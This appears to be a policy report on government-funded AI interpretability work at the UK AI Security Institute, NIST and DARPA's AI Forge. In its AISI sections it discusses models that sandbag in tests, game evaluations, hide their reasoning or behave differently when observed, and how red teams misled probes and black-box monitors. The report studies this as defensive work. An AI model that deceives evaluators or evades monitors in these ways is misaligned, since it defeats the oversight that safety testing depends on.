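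Not all of the $20 million should be counted as interpretability funding. DARPA's spending on explainable AI is fairly easy to follow because it had its own budget line. A grant for trustworthy AI, by contrast, may pay for work on fairness, privacy, public participation or explanation, and the split isn't clear from the title. The trustworthy label probably makes it easier to include explanation in a proposal, but harder to find out later how much a government spent on it.

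### From understanding to reliance

The case for including explanation in these lists usually runs as follows:

1. People rely on systems that they understand.
2. Explanations give people understanding.
3. Therefore explanations lead people to rely on AI when reliance is justified.

Phillips and colleagues illustrate their argument with a story about a co-author's father, who trusted a cancer treatment because he understood the oncologist's explanation of the disease and the possible treatments. They hope that AI could support doctors in the same way. They are careful about the link between explanation and trust, writing that "it can be assumed" that a system's failure to give reasons affects how much users trust it.

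The first premise holds for some people and some systems, but people also rely on many things they do not understand. Broniatowski's driver takes the car to the mechanic without knowing how the software detects a fault. She trusts the warning light because of its record or the manufacturer's.

The larger gap is between the premises and the conclusion, because only the conclusion uses the word "justified". The oncologist's manner would have won the father's trust even if the treatment had been wrong for him. Justified reliance, like DARPA's appropriate trust, requires people to accept good advice more readily than bad, so the argument needs another premise, that the understanding an explanation gives helps people tell the two apart. NIST's framework comes close to acknowledging this difficulty when it describes the assumption behind this part of the list as one about *perceptions* of risk,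 which arise when people cannot make sense of an output and which an explanation could improve without changing the risk.

An example like the earlier one with video clips shows how this can mislead an experimenter. The system again labels 80 of 100 clips correctly. Without explanations, the analyst accepts 68 of the 80 correct labels and 9 of the 20 wrong ones. She reverses the rest and gets 68 + 11 = 79 answers right. If explanations make her 10 percentage points more likely to accept any label, right or wrong, she accepts 76 of the correct labels and 11 of the wrong ones, and her score rises to 76 + 9 = 85.

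Her score has improved by six, although she is no better at spotting errors and now lets more of them through. In general, if the system is right with probability p and explanations raise the acceptance rate by d whether the advice is right or wrong, accuracy on a two-way choice changes by d(2p − 1), which is positive whenever the system is right more than half the time. A higher score therefore cannot show that people's reliance on the system is justified. Researchers have to report separately what people do when the advice is right and when it is wrong.

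### What happens when people see explanations

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether seeing how a model works helps people understand it and use it better. In preregistered experiments, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with help from a statistical model. The researchers varied how many inputs the model used and whether participants could see how it weighted them or saw only a black box. The models were functionally identical, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

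Participants who saw a clear model with few inputs were better at predicting its estimates, but they did not follow those estimates more closely. The better predictions support the second premise, at least for a model small enough to show in full. Participants who could see the model's workings were also less able to detect and correct its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. This fits Broniatowski's advice to give users no more detail than the decision requires.

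Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) looked at acceptance more directly in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* Participants judged whether reviews of beer and books were positive or negative, and answered reasoning questions from the law school admission test. They received advice from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. Some saw only its recommendation and confidence, and others also saw explanations.

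People working with the AI did better than either did alone, but explanations did not increase the gain. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. This result damages the argument's conclusion the most, because explanations should make people less likely to accept wrong advice.

Two reviews suggest that these findings apply beyond apartments and beer. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people with AI performed worse on average than the better of the two alone. Explanations from the system made no significant difference to this result. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) covered 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and users' trust.

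Together, the reviews suggest that explanations make people trust a system somewhat more, but they give little support to the claim that people then make better decisions. DARPA's user studies were similarly mixed. This should worry an agency that wants understandable AI in order to win public confidence, because it could win that confidence while its staff approve more of the system's mistakes.

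### What defenders of explanation reply

Defenders can answer that many of these experiments gave people little reason to read the explanations. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) propose that people weigh the effort of reading an explanation against its benefit. Across five studies, 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with advice from a simulated AI. If checking the explanation takes as much work as solving the maze, a sensible person in a hurry accepts the advice or ignores the explanation. When the maze was hard and the explanation made the advice easy to check, participants accepted fewer wrong answers. Larger rewards for a correct answer also reduced overreliance.

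This reply is good, and it narrows the original claim. An explanation helps when it makes an error easier to find. A highlighted path through a maze does this, because anyone can see where it crosses a wall. A list of the words that most influenced a decision on a job application may not, since the reader still has to judge the whole application to know whether the decision is right.

Designers can also make people think before they accept advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 participants, who had to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. Some had to decide for themselves before seeing the AI's suggestion, or wait for it, or ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance on the AI compared with simply showing explanations. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so an agency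 that chose its software by user satisfaction would tend to choose a design that reduced it less.

Another defence abandons the link between explanation and reliance and points to other uses of explanation. NIST notes that explainable systems are easier to debug, monitor and audit. Broniatowski reproduces a well-known case in which an image classifier mistook a husky for a wolf. LIME, the post hoc tool that varies a model's inputs, showed that the classifier had relied on the snow in the background. A developer who sees this knows what to fix, whether or not the explanation would make the public trust the classifier more. The OECD gives a different reason. A person who has lost a loan or a job may need an explanation to challenge the decision, and she has no choice about whether to rely on the system.

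## Interpretability as safety and security research: the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research body inside the British government that tests advanced AI models and looks for ways to make them safer. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects* (Cummings, 2026) dates the name change to February 2025. AISI calls itself the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security, and it has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including some from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

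NIST writes guidance for any organisation that uses AI, whereas AISI concentrates on the most capable models and on severe harm. AISI tests some models before their developers release them, and the results are useful only if a model behaves the same way later. AISI is interested in interpretability mostly because it fears that models will behave differently after the test.

### Where interpretability stands in the research agenda

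AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, covers six kinds of risk. Three concern people misusing AI for cyber-attacks, dangerous science or other crimes. The others are autonomous systems that escape human control, disruption to society as AI spreads, and AI that manipulates its users. Two further teams work on measuring models' abilities accurately. Three more work on solutions: safeguards to stop people from misusing or attacking a model, control to limit the damage a model could do if it tried to cause harm, and alignment research to stop it from trying.

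Interpretability has no separate heading in the agenda, but several teams plan to use it. The Autonomous Systems team is particularly worried about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms in a test, hiding a dangerous ability. The team is investigating linear probes that detect deception from a model's activations, alongside black-box techniques such as reading the model's written reasoning. The Control team may build probes into the systems that monitor AI agents working inside AI companies.

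The Alignment team wants help with the narrower problem of finding the inputs that would make a model behave maliciously. AISI likes this problem partly because researchers could solve it without "full neural network decompilation", which means translating the whole network into something a person can read.

The agenda therefore treats interpretability as one tool among several, and gives no reason to prefer a probe to a black-box test that detects sandbagging equally well at the same cost. AISI considers it essential to compare white-box methods with methods that need less access, since each may have advantages in different situations.

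AISI's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* lists "interpretability for worst-case guarantees" as one of three problems that alignment methods must together solve. Training may keep a model's average error rate low, but the remaining errors could follow a pattern that causes harm once people use the model.

Suppose a model gets 1 question in 100 wrong. If the errors are random, a company can ask each question five times and take the majority answer, which will be wrong about once in 100,000 questions. But if the model always fails on the same 1 per cent of questions, the majority answer will still be wrong once in 100. The average error rate is the same either way, so the company cannot tell from it which kind of model it has. AISI wants a way to rule out the second kind, especially when the errors would undermine human control.

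### Evaluators as the audience

AISI's explanations are for people who evaluate models or decide what to do about the results: its own researchers, officials in Britain and allied countries, and developers' safety teams. According to *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, a 2026 job advertisement for AISI's Model Transparency team, staff may also review developers' safety cases before the companies decide whether to deploy. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. So AISI also wants to check developers' claims, and white-box evidence could support or undermine them.

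The explanations here are for expert reviewers, not refused loan applicants. A reviewer can spend weeks on a long technical explanation, so the conflict NIST described between accuracy and readability matters less.

AISI fears that safety tests could give falsely reassuring results. Its advertisement describes models that detect and game evaluations, obscure their reasoning, or behave differently under observation. A company could test such a model honestly and still base its safety case on misleading results.

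The British government pays AISI's researchers, most of them between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, and shares the cost of some outside grants with companies and charities. AISI describes itself as an independent technical partner to AI developers. Its agenda mentions no power to block a release, so its influence depends on companies giving it access and acting on what it finds.

DARPA measured success by whether an explanation helped a person with a task. AISI needs a detection method that keeps working when someone tries to defeat it and when models become more capable. It will accept any method that meets both requirements, whether white-box or black-box.

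### Probes, sparse autoencoders and written reasoning

In 2025, AISI's White Box Control team studied sandbagging. The Model Transparency team now does this work. Joseph Bloom leads the team, and Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, advises it. "Transparency" in the team's name means how well evaluators can see what a model is doing, rather than disclosure, the word's usual meaning in law.

The simplest white-box tool is the linear probe, which turns the activations a₁ to aₙ at one point in the network into a score:

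s = v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + … + vₙaₙ + c

Researchers fit the numbers v and c to labelled examples so that s is high for deception and low for honesty. A monitor then raises an alarm whenever s passes a threshold. Calculating s takes very little computation compared with running the model, so the monitor could score every answer. But a threshold low enough to catch most deception will also produce more false alarms.

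A sparse autoencoder needs no labels at the start. Its features are patterns that add up to roughly the original activations:

a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

In this formula, a is the list of activations, each d is a fixed pattern, and each f is the strength of that pattern. Training pushes most of the strengths to zero for any given input. Researchers work out what a pattern means by looking at the texts in which it is strong. They might find a pattern nobody had thought to look for, such as one connected with being tested. But deception may not appear as a single pattern.

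Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Reading it is a black-box method because the text is an output. AISI has access to reasoning from several companies' models, and the Model Transparency team may build a benchmark to compare how easily people can monitor the models.

If a model writes that it intends to perform badly, a monitor can catch it. But its written reasoning may omit what led to the answer, and future models may do more of their reasoning in activations without writing it down. White-box methods are partly a backup, and AISI thinks they may play a crucial role if it can no longer rely on the written reasoning.

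They also require more cooperation from developers. A chain-of-thought monitor needs only the model's text, but a probe needs the model's activations, which outsiders can record only if the weights are public or the developer helps. The job advertisement offers pre-release access to several companies' models, but this access does not necessarily include the weights, and the experiments that the advertisement describes in detail use open-weight models.

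### How well detection works

*White Box Control at UK AISI*, a progress report on four investigations of sandbagging, describes early results that were very positive for white-box monitoring and later results that were less positive. Probes performed worse on models that the researchers had trained to underperform, though the decline varied from model to model.

In the fourth investigation, AISI staff looked for overt signs of sandbagging in data from the institute's past tests, across many models and tasks. They found none, although some models had shown awareness that they were being evaluated. This is mildly reassuring, but a search for overt signs could miss a model that hid its underperformance well.

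If real sandbagging is rare, a probe's false alarms can outnumber its correct ones. Suppose sandbagging occurs in 100 of 10,000 test runs, and a probe catches 90 per cent of those cases but also raises an alarm in 5 per cent of the honest runs. The probe then gives 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so about 15 per cent of its alarms are correct. Investigators would need a second method to tell which alarms were correct.

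AISI followed this work with a harder test, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, published in December 2025. A red team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions. A blue team received the models and their results on tests the red team had chosen. It had to judge which models were sandbagging and on which tests, and state its confidence in each judgement. The teams played a trial game and then a final game in two phases, with different methods available in each. The blue team could compare the five models with a weaker one that it knew was benign.

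AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* (2025) covers ten detection methods. Some are black-box, some use the models' internals, and others involve further training.

The blue team could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from the benign ones. The red team defeated the black-box approaches. Linear probes showed more promise, but the red team could also mislead them when the blue team used them in a straightforward way. White-box detection therefore did somewhat better than behavioural detection, but not well enough for an evaluator to rely on it.

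Five models are too few to rank the methods precisely. Tossing a coin for each model would classify at least four of the five correctly nearly 19 per cent of the time. Judging each model on several tests yields more data, but judgements of the same model are not independent. The result is still a problem for AISI's other work, because AISI publishes evaluations for governments to act on and warns that sandbagging could lead to incorrect safety assessments and policy decisions.

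### The Alignment Project and its backers

AISI also funds outside research through the Alignment Project, a grant fund it leads. The UK government announced the fund on 30 July 2025 in *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Researchers could apply for up to £1 million, and Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in computing credits.

In February 2026, new backers added £12 million. The table uses the lists in the launch announcement and in AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

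| | At the launch, July 2025 | Added by February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total funding | Over £15 million | £12 million more, making £27 million |
| Public bodies | AISI, UK Research and Innovation, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, the Canadian AI Safety Institute | The Australian industry department's AI Safety Institute |
| AI and technology companies | Anthropic, Amazon Web Services | OpenAI, Microsoft |
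| Research organisations, charities and investors | CIFAR (a Canadian research organisation), Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, the Safe AI Fund | The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures, Renaissance Philanthropy |

OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the £27 million total. The announcements do not give the British government's share, so the total does not measure British public spending. Some of the money comes from companies whose models AISI tests, and it helps pay for research on how to test those models. These companies have a legitimate use for the results, but they would also benefit if the fund avoided questions that are awkward for them. AISI had expert reviewers and a moderation board assess the full proposals.

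AISI's *Our priority research areas* limits the fund to two questions, which are how to stop AI systems from threatening "our collective security" even if they try, and how to design systems that do not try. My Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* reproduces the fund's list of research areas, ordered from most theoretical to most empirical. Interpretability is eighth, between cognitive science and benchmark design. Unlike the institute's own agenda, the fund treats interpretability as a separate field, with a page of problems for applicants.

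### The problems AISI wants researchers to solve

Lie detection comes first on that page. A probe trained on true and false statements may learn the wrong distinction. A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia may be mistaken or playing a character, and is lying only if it knows the answer and intends to mislead. AISI asks whether researchers can distinguish an intention to deceive from truth and from confidence. It also asks whether a probe might be detecting what the model expects its user to believe rather than what the model itself believes.

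AISI also asks whether there is a "universal" lying mechanism that every model would have to use when it deceives. If there were, a detector for that mechanism would work on future models too. If different models deceive in different ways, or one model deceives in several ways, each new model would need its own tests.

If a developer penalises a model whenever the detector raises an alarm, the model may become more honest or may learn to deceive in a way the detector misses, and the alarms would stop in either case. The same can happen by accident if information from the detector leaks into the training data. AISI asks how much such training weakens detectors, and whether a group of them would do better than a single probe. It also raises the possibility that models trained to keep secrets might be easier for white-box methods to catch.

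The second group of problems concerns future models. Sparse autoencoders are expensive to train, and training them to keep most features at zero can leave "holes" in those features. For example, a feature for European capitals might not activate on "Paris" because a separate Paris feature already accounts for it. A similar hole in a deception feature would be dangerous, since an evaluator would take the lack of activation as a good sign.

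More capable models may also use concepts that people do not have. AISI suggests testing interpretability on systems, such as chess programs, that already outperform people in a narrow field, and on models of biology. Researchers usually name a feature by highlighting the words that activate it, which they could not do if a future model reasoned without writing words. AISI would also like AI agents that can find strange behaviour and diagnose its internal cause.

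In the third group, researchers change a model's activations while it runs, a technique called activation steering. An evaluator might suppress the model's internal signal that it is being tested, or alter one of its beliefs, and then see how it behaves. Steering might also reveal the abilities of a sandbagging model. AISI notes that nobody has yet shown any such method to be a reliable, central technique. Changing an activation may also disturb other parts of the computation, so the new behaviour could be a side effect of the intervention. As an alternative, AISI proposes rewording the prompt until the model no longer treats it as a test.

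The last group is again about the inputs that would make a model behave maliciously, which AISI calls "bad contexts". Ordinary testing can easily miss them. If testers try 10,000 prompts and see no malicious behaviour, they can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000, and only if their prompts resemble real use. With a million uses a day, that could still mean up to about 300 incidents. AISI asks whether a model's internals contain enough information to construct such inputs directly. If so, developers could train the model to behave well on those inputs.

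### The first awards

AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, fewer than 8 per cent of the total. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*. If the full £27 million went to these 60 projects, the average grant was £450,000.

AISI's announcement does not give the number of interpretability awards. It describes the winners as coming from fields "like mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and more" and presents three projects, none under the heading of interpretability.

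The closest of the three is Scientist AI, from LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who also sits on the fund's advisory board. LawZero is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. They communicate in ordinary language so that people can inspect the reasoning. The project designs a more readable system rather than examining an existing one, and LawZero will have to show that the written exchange matches what the components compute.

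The second project uses economic theory to study rules and incentives for AI systems. In the third, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on a training method with more predictable outcomes. The method might reduce the need to investigate a model after training, but it is not a way to investigate one.

Another award is more closely related to AISI's interpretability problems. The ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen, Germany, announced two years of British government funding for Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping to study models' awareness that they are being tested. The grant will support five full-time researchers. AISI's interpretability page lists the same problem and cites Abdelnabi's earlier work on it, so the team may well use white-box methods. The institute described the grant more broadly as funding for AI safety and security.

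Canada funded four more projects as a partner in the Alignment Project. Each receives $165,000 for one year, with a possible second year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). The directors of the Canadian programme said the projects would contribute to making AI "safe, trustworthy and interpretable", but none is mainly about interpretability.

Two of them would still help. Yonatan Kahn of the University of Toronto plans to generate training data from simulated physics, so that researchers know the true quantities behind the data and can check whether a model has learned them. Interpretability researchers often have no known quantities to check against. Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta is applying statistics for rare events to failures that ordinary tests would almost never reveal, and bad contexts are difficult for the same reason.

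Counting the £27 million as interpretability funding would therefore be a mistake. The second round is in doubt. In February the UK government promised in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* that the round would open in the summer of 2026. By August AISI had closed applications and thought it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

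### Whether the change of name changed the work

The change from "safety" to "security" can be read as AISI narrowing its work towards national security. Its agenda prioritises risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, and its partners include the National Cyber Security Centre and the defence ministry's science laboratory. The six risk areas do not include bias or discrimination, although NIST and the European expert group list fairness alongside explanation.

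The timing of the Challenge Fund also fits this reading. The fund, described in AISI's *Grants*, opened on 5 March 2025, soon after the name change. It offered up to £200,000 per project and gave cyber-attacks and AI misuse as examples. When the Alignment Project began in July, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, connected AISI's alignment work with "safeguarding our national security".

The other reading is that the technical work continued under a new name. The Alignment team's stated aim is to ensure that AI systems are honest as they develop beyond human-level ability, which is very different from the usual work of a security agency. AISI also continued its work on harm to society. It had announced its Systemic AI Safety Grants at the Seoul summit, before the change of name, and announced 20 awards afterwards in *Strengthening AI Resilience*. The agenda lists societal resilience as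 a new activity for 2025, and other researchers at AISI study people's emotional attachment to chatbots.

For interpretability, the second reading fits the evidence better. After February 2025, AISI launched the Alignment Project, put interpretability on its list of research areas and published the sandbagging study. The two descriptions also overlap. A model that hides its ability to attack computer networks is both a safety problem and a security problem, and the same probe might detect it in either case. But most of this evidence dates from after the change, so it shows more clearly that alignment work survived than that its share of AISI's effort stayed the same.

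The first reading is more persuasive for uses of interpretability outside AISI's list of severe risks. A researcher could use the same probes to check whether a hiring model relies on applicants' sex, but would have trouble presenting the project as a response to a threat to collective security.

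## Interpretability as a national-security priority: the US AI Action Plan and AI Forge

AISI studies interpretability because a dangerous model might fool its testers. But the US government made it a priority in July 2025 because it wants its armed forces and intelligence agencies to make fuller use of advanced AI, whose behaviour is still hard to predict. The White House set out this reasoning in a short passage of the AI Action Plan, and DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) have since based a programme called AI Forge on it.

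### From unexplained outputs to public money

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) calls for government investment in research on AI interpretability, control and robustness. It argues that engineers know in general terms how large language models work, but often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output. This can make a system hard to predict, and therefore hard to use in defence, national security or any other work where lives are at stake. According to the plan, research breakthroughs would help the United States use AI to its "fullest potential" in national security.

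The step from explanation to prediction is the weakest in the argument. People often predict things they cannot explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, because they had seen it work in earlier patients. An agency could likewise test a model on thousands of tasks and estimate its error rate without studying its internals. Explanations do not guarantee good predictions either. In DARPA's earlier XAI programme, people who could better describe a game-playing agent still could not reliably predict its next move.

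The argument is more convincing for conditions that nobody has tested. Suppose a model identifies armoured vehicles correctly in 97 per cent of test images, all taken in sunshine. A commander cannot infer from that score how the model will perform on a cloudy day. If an engineer finds that the model relies on the vehicles' shadows, she can predict that it will fail under cloud before anyone depends on it in those conditions. Armies often operate in conditions that their testers did not foresee, so this kind of prediction is worth funding.

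The case for government funding is less clear. Some leading AI companies already use interpretability techniques, and the White House gives no reason to think they will do too little on their own. DARPA's guide to AI Forge says that industry neglects many national-security problems because they have no immediate commercial payoff. That is plausible for tracing an AI agent's actions across a military network, but less so for finding out why a model gave a particular answer, because banks and hospitals would pay for that too.

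The White House put the passage in the plan's "Accelerate AI Innovation" part, beside items on deregulation and open models. Measures for testing whether models could help someone build weapons are in a different part, on international diplomacy and security. The plan presents interpretability mainly as a way to use more AI. It does not mention that a commander would also benefit from learning that a system is unfit for a mission.

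### Three recommendations and their progress

The passage ends with three recommended actions:

1. DARPA should lead a technology development programme on interpretability, control and robustness, in collaboration with CAISI and NSF.
2. The forthcoming National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan should give priority to fundamental advances in all three.
3. The departments of defence, energy and homeland security, together with CAISI, NSF and academics, should coordinate a hackathon in which university researchers test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, control over their use and security flaws.

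The first recommendation led to AI Forge. The second depends on a strategic plan that the White House science office does not appear to have published by October 2026, more than 14 months after the Action Plan called it "forthcoming". The office took public comments from 29 April to 29 May 2025 on how to rewrite the previous administration's 2023 plan. According to NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* (2025), the new plan will cover federal research over the next three to five years. Its absence matters because it could influence AI research spending at every agency, while AI Forge is a single programme.

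*America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit by the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, covers all 103 of the Action Plan's recommendations as of 27 August 2026. It classes 7 as completed, 54 as partly implemented, 9 as in progress and 33 as not publicly verifiable. It concludes that agencies have done best where they could carry out a recommendation by issuing a document. The audit does not discuss interpretability separately, but AI Forge fits this pattern. By 27 August it had produced a guide, a request for information and a call for proposals, but no research results.

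### The missing words "safety" and "alignment"

The plan uses "safety" only in the term "safety-critical" and never uses "alignment" in its technical sense. For example, the White House wants CAISI to evaluate Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points". The plan's call for "trustworthy" AI tools appears in a paragraph about ideological bias.

The AI Action Plan covers some of the subject matter of safety research under other names. The White House asks CAISI to evaluate whether advanced models could help people carry out cyber-attacks or develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It also asks CAISI to look for backdoors and "other malicious behavior" in AI systems from rival countries.

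DARPA's guide to AI Forge defines AI control as techniques for building systems that "reliably execute human intent", which is close to what most researchers call alignment. It also warns of "internal misalignment", in which an agent's learned goals diverge from what its operator intended. AISI, by contrast, treats control and alignment as separate fields. An alignment researcher could therefore apply to AI Forge under control, but would need to read the definition to know this.

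### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

CAISI got its name seven weeks before the White House released the plan. It began under the Biden administration as the US AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department office that studied AI risks and advised on reducing them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the new name on 3 June 2025, in the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). Britain's institute had replaced "safety" with "security" in its name four months earlier, but the new American name uses neither word.

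Lutnick's reasons were partly political, according to CIO Dive. He complained that censorship and regulation had long been imposed under the "guise" of national security, and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. Even so, much of the work he gave CAISI concerns national security. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons among the "demonstrable risks" CAISI was to focus on, and also mentions foreign influence through rivals' AI systems. CAISI remained part of NIST and became industry's main government contact for testing and joint research, according to NIST (2025).

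Observers disagreed about how much had changed. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation thought the institute's core mission would continue under a new name (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Carvao (2025) saw a shift in national priorities, away from long-term risk and public accountability and towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness.

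CAISI's later work gives some support to both MacKenzie and Carvao. The Wilson Center reports that CAISI has published evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 and, with Britain's AISI, a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's cyber abilities. The testing continued, as MacKenzie expected, but all three models come from Chinese companies, which fits Carvao's point about competition. CAISI may also test American models without publishing the results.

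A focus on demonstrable risks could lead to less work on interpretability. Researchers can demonstrate that a model helps with a cyber-attack by asking it for help and recording the answer, but they cannot demonstrate sandbagging this way, because the model is deliberately underperforming. AISI hopes white-box methods will help detect it. CAISI is connected to interpretability research through its part in AI Forge, although DARPA leads the programme.

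### How research and advocacy groups responded

Several groups had asked for something similar before the plan came out. The Institute for Progress (IFP) had urged the White House to launch "R&D moonshots" on the reliability and security of AI. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) had gone further, calling for agencies to favour interpretable AI when buying systems for high-stakes uses and to sign research agreements with AI companies and interpretability organisations.

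The White House adopted the idea of funding research but not a buying preference for interpretable systems. The plan does use procurement for another purpose, restricting federal contracts for advanced language models to developers who keep their systems free of "top-down ideological bias". FAS's proposed preference might have influenced companies more than a research grant, since a developer that loses a contract because nobody can explain its model has a direct reason to fund the research itself. But agencies would first need a reliable test of interpretability, and none exists for large language models.

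In CNAS's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a set of comments by researchers at the Center for a New American Security, Caleb Withers praised the passage, writing that national-security agencies cannot be passive consumers of AI and should send companies a "demand signal" for interpretable, controllable and robust systems. His colleague Ruby Scanlon, commenting on the neighbouring item on basic AI research, said it was important to watch whether the funding followed.

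The plan's passage on interpretability, control and robustness falls under one of 30 headings, contains 3 of the 103 recommendations and gives no budget. Americans for Responsible Innovation overstated the passage's importance by placing its call for "major investment" at the heart of the plan. When Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, testified to Congress in January 2026, he summarized the plan as three priorities: removing barriers to innovation, securing energy and exporting American technology. Bullock also liked the plan, but the first of his ten highlights was the section on government evaluations of national-security risks.

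### How DARPA chose the problems

DARPA held a workshop for AI Forge in January 2026. The participants included representatives of eight leading AI companies, the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies, and people from other parts of government. DARPA reports that they reached consensus on the programme's research challenges. Its account mentions no universities, although universities are to do the research.

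On 1 June 2026 DARPA published the guide, which contains 15 challenges, five each for interpretability, control and robustness. The agency gave universities three weeks to describe what they could contribute and received nearly 130 responses. It plans to revise the challenges every six months because the field changes quickly.

Matthew Marge, the programme's manager, argues that some research needs both the AI companies' computing power and the deep, mission-driven work that universities can do. DARPA tells companies that they can help shape the "verification infrastructure" for future AI systems by taking part. Consulting them makes sense because they know best how their models work and where they fail, but they also have an interest in which methods the government later uses to check their products. Universities had no comparable say at the workshop.

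### The five interpretability challenges

DARPA defines interpretability broadly, to include an AI system's behaviour and impacts as well as its decisions. The guide's stated goal is "operational interpretability", which means methods that suit particular users and whose performance researchers have measured on tasks resembling real missions. The table summarises the five challenges and how far each depends on a model's internals.

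| Challenge | What the research should achieve | Does it need the model's internals? |
|---|---|---|
| Causal interpretability | Identify the mechanisms behind a decision and predict how they behave under stress | Yes |
| Black-box failure analysis | Find the cause of a failure that appears only after many steps | No, by design |
| Automated interpretability | Produce verified explanations for different users, from text, images, sound and sensor data | Probably, for some methods |
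| Interpretability of agents | Trace an agent's goals, plans, memory and use of tools | Partly |
| Evaluation of AI for science | Judge whether AI-generated research is correct and reproducible | Not necessarily |

The causal challenge is the closest to mechanistic interpretability. DARPA wants methods that still work on large models and that show how a model's internal logic shifts during operation. A mechanism that explains a model's answers in the laboratory may not explain them when an enemy is jamming its sensors. DARPA also suggests applying the same tools to models trained on scientific data, where they might reveal concepts that scientists do not yet have.

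The challenge on black-box failures is closer to accident investigation. Suppose an agent manages spare parts for an air base and, after 200 steps, sends the wrong engine. The mistake may have begun at step 12, when it misread a part number and stored the result. Investigators could replay the episode 200 times, changing a different step each time, to see which change prevents the failure. If two mistakes together caused the failure, there are 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 pairs of steps to test. Models often respond differently to the same input, so investigators might repeat each of these replays 20 times, for a total of 398,000 runs. They may also be unable to recreate what other people and systems did at the time.

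DARPA therefore asks for tools that monitor agents continuously and keep verifiable records of their interactions, so that operators can work out afterwards who or what was responsible. Such tools are needed, particularly when a company will not release its model's weights. They count as interpretability if the word means finding out why a system produced its output, but not under the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which concerns a model's inner workings.

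The third challenge is scale. Experts now do much interpretability work by hand, one model and one behaviour at a time, and DARPA wants to automate it. According to the guide, automation could produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives" that lead people to trust a system too much, so teams must also build in continuous checking. If a system writes 1,000 explanations a day and 30 are false, a checker that catches 80 per cent of the false ones still misses 6. Those 6 could be the most convincing, especially if the checker is a similar model that makes similar mistakes.

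The fourth challenge applies to agents, which plan, use software tools and update their memory in a loop. Operators need to know why an agent took a series of actions, and explaining one word of its output isn't enough. DARPA suggests reconstructing the agent's internal state and looking for behavioural "fingerprints" of common failures. When a monitor detects unexpected behaviour, the interpretability tools should generate hypotheses about the cause that researchers can test.

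The science challenge stretches the usual meaning of interpretability the most. It concerns how people can judge an AI system's research when the system knows more than they do and nobody yet has the right answer. DARPA suggests structured advice from experts, AI systems that help with evaluation, and tests of whether those evaluators are reliable. The research should produce "traceable evidence packages", which identify errors and combine uncertain judgements into an assessment that other scientists can use.

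Most of this is evaluation. A mathematician can check a proof line by line without knowing how the model found it, and a chemist can test a predicted compound in the laboratory. The White House listed evaluation and AI-enabled science under their own headings. The work overlaps with interpretability in that evaluators would also assess a system's explanations and causal accounts. NSF's role in the programme may help explain why a challenge about science appears in a guide to national security, but the guide gives no reason for placing it under interpretability.

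Some interpretability methods also appear under the other two headings. For control, DARPA suggests activation steering and representation engineering, which both work with a model's internal representations. For robustness, it asks for tests that detect the effects of backdoors. A total of the awards under the interpretability heading will therefore include some work that never examines a model's internals and miss some that does.

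### From the forum to a twelve-month award

DARPA does not make the awards directly. Universities join a forum, and a non-profit organisation, Riverside Research, runs the competition and holds the contracts. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, a page by the company that operates the programme's website, describes the process:

1. A university joins the forum, and Riverside Research sends members a call for proposals.
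2. The university submits an abstract of up to five pages on one challenge.
3. The AI Forge Governing Council chooses which teams will present their ideas at a Pitch Day.
4. After the presentations, the council selects the winners.
5. Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each winning university.
6. The team works for 12 months and demonstrates its results to the council.

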